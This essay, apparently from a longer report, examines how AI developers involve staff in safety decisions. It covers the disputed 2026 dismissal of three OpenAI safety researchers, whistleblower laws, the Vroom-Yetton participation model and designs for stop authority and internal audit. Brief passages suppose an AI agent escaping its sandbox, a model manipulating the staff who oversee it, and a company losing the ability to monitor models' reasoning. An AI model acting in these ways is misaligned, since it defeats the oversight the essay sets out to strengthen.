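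Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, describes what led up to the dismissals. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and he later shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

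On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a week later, in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that the company generally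 keeps employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers deny leaking anything and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak said managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said managers told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

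OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

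The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it against the researchers because they were troublesome. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal for work but had not criticised the company. OpenAI has not published such evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have kept three less outspoken employees who had done the same things.

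The case resembles that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi finds it credible that OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. The two disputed dismissals may make staff more cautious about talking to outsiders, though they do not establish a policy of retaliation.

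On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said also shares responsibility for overseeing safety. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Later that month, Anthropic gave its staff such a rule, telling them to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

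OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. They had feared that it would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. But the assessors' access was narrower than Altman had promised. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

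Such a rule may discourage the employees who have the most to report. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang had already worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they now feared raising safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but OpenAI would have trouble disproving his claim, because frightened employees are unlikely to tell their employer that they are afraid.

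The members of Congress who described the earlier warnings wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers for sharing safety information and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight. They also asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They gave the company until 13 November to answer, but it is not legally required to answer a letter from individual members.

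### Whose views go unheard

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers even though they were hard to replace. Being hard to replace seems to protect employees when many might leave together, or when the company values their work more than the trouble they cause. A company may find it easier to lose a safety researcher than someone who makes its next model more capable.

Staff who are hard to replace can use their influence for whatever they want. In 2026 many of them wanted more caution, but a star researcher could also threaten to leave unless the company relaxed its security or gave a risky project more computing power. Being good at training models does not make someone a good judge of how much danger the public should accept.

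Junior testers, contractors who try to provoke harmful behaviour, and staff on employer-sponsored visas may be the first to see a problem but have little bargaining power. People who work on misuse or harm to users may also have less influence than those who design models. The public has none of this influence, although it bears much of the risk. Wang estimates that at least 90% of staff did not sign the petition, which was the broadest of these efforts. Nobody knows how many of them disagreed with it and how many were afraid to sign.

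Researchers could also lose their advantage as AI systems take over more of their work. A formal right, such as authority for whoever is on call to order a stop, would remain even if the people who held it became easy to replace.

### Legal protection for people who report risks

Whistleblower laws limit what an employer may do to someone who reports a danger, but they do not give staff a say in safety decisions. The protection matters most to people without scarce skills. The table compares California's SB 53, the European Union's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress.

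| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Most other staff, contractors, and reports to journalists or nonprofits |
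| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Dangers that break no EU law |
| US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal authorities or Congress | Reports to journalists or nonprofits |

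SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform its officers and directors every quarter. A tester could therefore get a warning to the board even if the chief executive ignored it, although the board would not have to act on it. Someone outside the protected group, such as an engineer on a product team, has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected legal violations.

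The European whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect someone who goes public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no suitable action in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The code of practice that accompanies the act partly covers dangers that break no law, because its signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. It is uncertain how far the rules or the code would help an employee in San Francisco whose contract is with an American company.

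The federal bill would apply throughout the United States and would cover contractors and conduct that is dangerous but lawful. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and could not sign these rights away in an exit agreement. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

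The dismissals at OpenAI show the limits of SB 53. The act does not cover messages to METR or Greenblatt because neither is on its list of permitted recipients. It might cover concerns the researchers raised with their superiors, if a court agreed that losing the ability to monitor models posed a specific and substantial danger. The researchers would then have to show that these reports contributed to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and could no longer simply decline to explain its reasons.

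## Conditions under which participation helps

Legal protection makes it safer for staff to warn of a danger, but a developer still has to choose which decisions staff take part in and how much say they get. More participation is not always better. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff had also forced the return of a chief executive whom the board did not trust.

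### The Vroom-Yetton model

Vroom and Yetton's *Leadership and Decision-Making* (1973) gives managers rules for choosing how much to involve staff in each decision. The rules cover five methods, which Saylor Academy's *Leadership and Decision-Making* lists from least to most participation. A manager can decide alone with the information she has, collect facts from her staff and then decide alone, consult some of them one at a time, consult them together, or let the group decide.

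The manager chooses between the methods by answering seven questions, and her answers rule some of them out. Does the quality of the decision matter? Does she have enough information? Is the problem structured, meaning she knows which facts she needs and where to find them? Does success depend on staff accepting the decision? Would they accept one she made alone? Do they share the organisation's goals? Are they likely to disagree with each other?

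| What the manager finds | Methods she should avoid |
|---|---|
| Quality matters and she lacks information | Deciding alone with what she has |
| Quality matters, she lacks information and the problem is unstructured | Both ways of deciding alone; consulting staff one at a time |
| Quality matters and staff do not share the organisation's goals | Letting the group decide |
| Success depends on staff accepting the decision, and they might reject one she made alone | Both ways of deciding alone |
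| The same, and staff are likely to disagree with each other | Both ways of deciding alone; consulting staff one at a time |
| Success depends on acceptance, staff might reject a decision she made alone, and either quality does not matter or they share the organisation's goals | Everything except letting the group decide |

If more than one method remains, a manager who is short of time picks the one with the least participation. Vroom and Arthur Jago published a revised version in 1988, in which managers answer most questions on a scale and can take severe time limits into account.

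Suppose a chief executive applies the original rules to decide whether to go ahead with a release after inconclusive tests. The quality of the decision matters, she knows less than the testers, and nobody is sure which further facts would settle the question, so she has to bring everyone together. If the product team cares only about its deadline, she should make the decision herself after the meeting. If everyone in the room shares the company's goals, and the release needs their support, which they might not give if she decided alone, she should let the group decide.

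The question about goals suits safety decisions poorly because it concerns the organisation's goals. A tester who cares more about strangers than about the company's deadline would count as not sharing them, so the rules would keep the decision away from her, although the public might want her to have more power. The five methods help a manager decide how to share her own authority. They include neither a veto nor stop authority, so they don't help determine when someone else should be able to block her.

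### Tests of the model

Some early evidence supported the rules. Margerison and Glube (1979), in *Leadership Decision-Making*, found that workers were more productive and more satisfied with their supervision when their leaders agreed with the rules. The workplaces used similar technology and did similar work, which makes the comparison fairer. A thesis, *Leadership decision making* (1978), reports the same result, probably from the same data. It adds that leaders with a strong preference for participation had less satisfied workers, and that this preference did not correlate with productivity. Fitting the method to the decision therefore seems to have mattered more than how much participation the leaders favoured. But the leaders had not been trained in the rules, so agreeing with them may simply be a sign of good judgement, which would help a leader in many other ways.

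Much of the other evidence comes from managers' accounts of their own decisions. *Testing the Incremental Validity of the Vroom-Jago Versus Vroom-Yetton Models* (Field and Andrews, 1998) found in three samples of these accounts that decisions closer to the advice of the revised model, Vroom-Jago, were rated more effective. These accounts may be biased, because a manager whose project succeeded may remember consulting more people than she did.

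An experiment in *The Impact of Leaders' Implicit Theories of Employee Participation* (1999) supports this suspicion. Researchers told some leaders to decide autocratically and others to involve their groups, then gave them good feedback, bad feedback or none. After good feedback, leaders' beliefs about what effective leaders do changed how they described their own behaviour. Group members' ratings changed too, but only under participative leaders, so asking subordinates instead does not completely solve the problem.

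Erffmeyer (1983), in *The Vroom-Yetton Model of Decision Making*, avoided some of these weaknesses. She asked 42 leaders to report five current decisions each. Three to five subordinates of each leader also rated the decisions, immediately afterwards and again later. Decisions that followed the rules had better ratings among nurses and business managers, but not among university administrators or fraternity and sorority presidents. University administrators, like research directors, often manage specialists who are used to independence, so an AI developer should be cautious about relying on the rules.

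Participation can also win support for a bad decision. Ettling and Jago (1988), in *Participation Under Conditions of Conflict*, gave 40 groups of five a problem likely to divide them. Members accepted the leader's solution more readily after a group discussion than after one-to-one consultation, and the quality of the solution did not significantly affect how readily they accepted it. An executive could therefore win staff support for an unsafe release by discussing it with them as a group.

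### Six conditions

These studies, together with the evidence on groups, hazardous work and AI developers, suggest that participation is most likely to improve a safety decision when:

- staff know relevant things that the decision-maker does not;
- their interests favour a good decision;
- they can object without fear of punishment;
- what they say can still change the result;
- there is time to hear them, or everyone has agreed on a stop rule beforehand;
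- they can see the information they need despite the company's secrets.

Research supports the conditions about knowledge and dissent best. Those about company shares and secrecy rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

**Knowledge** helps only if group members share it, which most groups in the hidden-profile experiments failed to do. One remedy is constructive controversy, in which people openly debate opposing views to reach a joint solution. *Constructive controversy research in the business organizational context*, a review of studies in companies, found that this method supports decision-making and learning, but called for experiments or field studies to strengthen the evidence.

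Alper, Tjosvold and Law (1998), in *Interdependence and controversy in group decision making*, found that competitive goals appeared to interfere with constructive controversy in self-managing teams. A tester whose bonus depends on finding dangers and an engineer whose bonus depends on the release date have competitive goals. Shares in the company give both a reason to care about its value, but the public's interest may be different.

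A company should not assume that a staff vote would represent the public, because employees who own shares can gain from a release that puts the public at risk. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million. Delaying a model by three weeks would reduce their value by 1%, while releasing it now would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that halves their value. The delay would cost her $20,000, and the extra risk would cost her $10,000 on average. She is financially better off if the company releases now, even if an accident would do far more damage outside the company. Not everyone decides based on money, though. A former OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign an exit agreement.

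Protection for dissent may determine whether group decisions help. *Manager behavior, leadership style, and subordinate performance* (1987) covered 89 managers and 358 of their subordinates. Settling conflicts through group decisions was associated with better performance by subordinates when managers treated conflict as sufficiently legitimate, and with worse performance when they did not. Managers may find it easier to tolerate disagreement in a team that already performs well, so the study does not prove that tolerance caused the difference. It still suggests that a company could do worse with review meetings than without them if staff expect punishment for objecting, as some at OpenAI may since the 2026 dismissals.

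Staff input also has to arrive while it can still change the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can record an objection after the decision, so its files show that someone listened even though the objection could no longer change anything. Ettling and Jago's result is another reason to check for this, because staff who leave a meeting content may have had no effect on the decision.

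When there will be no time for discussion, people can agree in advance on what will trigger a stop. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices move beyond a limit they set while markets were calm.

**Secrecy** restricts who can take part, but reviewers need not see everything. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests tiered access, secure rooms for reading sensitive material, and access that expires. A developer could use the same methods to show a staff panel the results of dangerous-capability tests without revealing how it trained the model. If the panel cannot see the crucial evidence, though, its members have to rely on the company's account of it.

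### Three decisions that need different arrangements

The table applies the conditions to three decisions that an AI developer may face.

| | Halting a training run after an alarm | Releasing a model on mixed evidence | Rewriting the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the relevant knowledge | A few people on call | Testers, security staff and product teams | Everyone who applies the rules |
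| Whose interests could distort the decision | The team that wants to finish the run | Executives and staff who own shares | Executives whom the rules restrict |
| What protection must cover | Mistaken stops | Objections to a product the company wants | Criticism of the executives' proposals |
| When input can change the result | When the company writes the stop rule | Before the company promises a date | While the text is still a draft |
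| Time available | Minutes | Days or weeks | Months |
| Need for secrecy | High, but few people need access | High for some test details | Low, because the framework is public |
| Best arrangement | One person can stop the run; others decide whether to restart it | Consultation as a group, a named decision-maker and independent approval | Wide consultation, then approval by the board |

An engineer who gets an alarm at night has no time to consult colleagues before deciding whether to stop a run. If she waits, an agent may leave its sandbox, whereas a mistaken stop usually loses only a few hours of computing. Colleagues can contribute most beforehand, by helping to decide which alerts require a stop. They can contribute again after the run has stopped, when there is time to talk. The project's leader has an interest in restarting the run, so someone outside the project should approve the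 restart after hearing from the engineer.

For a **release on mixed evidence**, the relevant facts are spread across several teams and there is time to collect them. Reviewers should write down their views before they meet, so that the first confident speaker does not decide the outcome. Under the Vroom-Yetton rules, the chief executive would consult the group and then decide, which is close to OpenAI's present procedure. But this leaves the final decision with someone who has a large interest in the release. Also requiring approval from people who own no shares would reduce this problem, and is most valuable when the company is about to publish a model's weights. As the earlier voting example suggested, one reviewer could be allowed to delay the release briefly, while several would have to approve it.

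**Rewriting the framework** is slow and affects every later decision. Testers know which rules are vague or impossible to follow, and they have to apply the new ones, so their knowledge and acceptance matter. Under the Vroom-Yetton rules, this could justify letting the staff decide. That would be risky if most of them own shares and a competitor is catching up. It seems better to give all staff the draft, answer their objections in writing, and have the board approve the text before it takes effect. The public could comment too, because the company will publish the framework anyway. The board should treat weakening a rule as partly irreversible, since it can restore the old text but cannot recall weights that the company published in the meantime.

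### Named decision-makers and recorded challenges

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that one named person should be responsible for every important decision. A record would list that person, the people who provided evidence, and anyone who objected in advance, with their objections. It would also show whether the decision could still be reversed and, later, how it turned out. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the decision-maker but not those who objected, so that a junior employee could object without being penalized.

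The design handles dissent well and is good at showing whether objections changed anything. It suits decisions about a release or a new framework better than an alarm, when the engineer should stop the run first and write the record later. The hardest requirement to meet is that the challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. Hardly any employee with shares would meet it, so a developer would need outside challengers or staff paid only in cash.

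No AI developer appears to have adopted the whole design. OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, but it named nobody as responsible for the training pauses of 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older practices with similar features, from juries to flight recorders. They chose the examples themselves and acknowledge that the practices dealt with slower hazards, so the list cannot show how well the design would work for AI. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in the idea.

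### A pause that any employee can start

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She takes no position on whether it should. In her design, any member of staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can have a designated colleague halt a training run. That colleague has no contact with the AI model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

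The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If those teams find the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume training, so some of its members would have to be on call.

Requiring more senior approval for longer pauses limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose each of 50 employees halts a run by mistake once every 100 months on average, so that the project has a mistaken pause about every two months. The project would lose almost no time if each pause lasted an hour, but nearly a quarter of its time if each lasted two weeks.

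Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the most cautious choice is to let any member of staff pause the project immediately. She recognises that someone could sabotage the project by pretending to be worried about safety, but expects that requiring senior approval after an hour would limit this. Staff could instead request a pause and wait for a quick review. Which is better depends on how fast people could lose control of a system, and experts disagree about that.

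OpenAI has tried part of this idea. Its on-call teams can pause research in response to an alert. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let ordinary employees act on a suspicion, so a tester could respond to something the monitoring missed.

She also suggests a way to settle less urgent disagreements, modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and are not the employee's superiors. The employee can appeal, and in the AI project could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. An AI developer could copy this quickly. But fear of retaliation has often kept staff at US agencies from using similar channels, so staff may not trust even a good procedure.

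### Internal audit that reports to the board

Internal auditors check an organisation's controls and report directly to its board, which makes it harder for a chief executive to suppress their findings. Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors could examine three layers of an AI developer: its models, the security systems around them, and its governance. Governance includes pre-release checks, channels for raising concerns, and executives' power to override controls. For example, an auditor could establish how often OpenAI's leadership rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, something none of the company's four outside assessors will check.

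An annual audit would help most by improving the board's access to information, and it could reveal whether staff input ever changes decisions. It would seldom help with a decision already under way. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so the company might release three between annual audits. More frequent audits would be more useful but would take up more of the safety teams' time. Audits of governance stay relevant longer than audits of models because committees and approval rules change less often than models do.

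The company also has to choose who does the auditing. Its own employees can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but an outside firm may be more independent. A compromise is to employ a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when needed.

Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks, but in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The White House accord has since added a promise of external, not internal, audits. An internal auditor cannot stop a release, so the board would have to act on the findings. A body with power can fail to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

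### The case for concentrated authority

A chief executive with full authority can halt dangerous work across the whole company without persuading the teams that want to continue. Staff with shares might have voted against the training pauses of 2026. A single decision-maker can also weigh all the risks together, while a committee may agree on a compromise that addresses none of them well. Having one decision-maker also makes it clear who is responsible if the decision goes wrong.

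Secrecy is another good reason to limit how many people participate. If each person who knew a secret had a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with ten people and 87% with 200. Some of a developer's secrets could help criminals or hostile governments, so leaks can endanger the public as well as profits.

The argument from speed is strongest for stopping work, and one person on call can do that as fast as a chief executive. People at the top also need to hear about the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Any government official could write a warning, so a powerful decision-maker was informed faster through a channel open to people far below.

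Clear accountability is compatible with participation. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want one named decision-maker, but they would require that person to answer objections before deciding. Naming someone has little effect unless others can impose consequences on that person. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Too much personal risk can also do harm, because a frightened executive may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

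Secrecy is a stronger reason not to tell the whole company than not to tell a small panel. With the same 1% chance of a leak per person, adding five reviewers to the ten people who already know a secret would raise the chance of a leak from about 10% to 14%. The increase would be smaller if, as is likely, some reviewers already knew it. A tester who has no effective way to object inside the company also has more reason to talk to a journalist.

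In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the president could halt training alone, while the board would need more than a simple majority to let a model pass each checkpoint. Because one person can stop training, the design keeps most of the speed that helps in an emergency, but it works less well when stopping is itself dangerous.

### How far competition limits internal rules

Competition may leave a company little freedom to use any of these arrangements. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Someone with a veto at such a company would find it hard to ignore those commitments,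 and executives could remove the veto if it became too expensive.

A short pause or a single refused release can probably make the world at least slightly safer. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a disastrous model in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If better internal rules halve the risk at one company, the overall chance falls to 38%, and if all five adopt them, it falls to 23%. One company can thus reduce the overall risk slightly, unless its restraint leads competitors to take more risks, but most of the benefit requires the others to follow.

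Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore begin with steps that do not slow a company down, such as publishing who can stop what. Binding stops would come later, under a contract that takes effect only when enough developers have signed it. No developer would have to go first. However, developers that never signed could carry on, and signatories might withdraw or move their work abroad. Customers could also reward a careful company if they found its models easier to defend to patients or regulators. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this will happen only if customers ask about safety and act on the answers.

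Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single national project would remove competition between domestic companies and could set one threshold for pausing. It would still compete with projects in other countries, and employees who objected to its decisions could no longer threaten to leave for a domestic rival.
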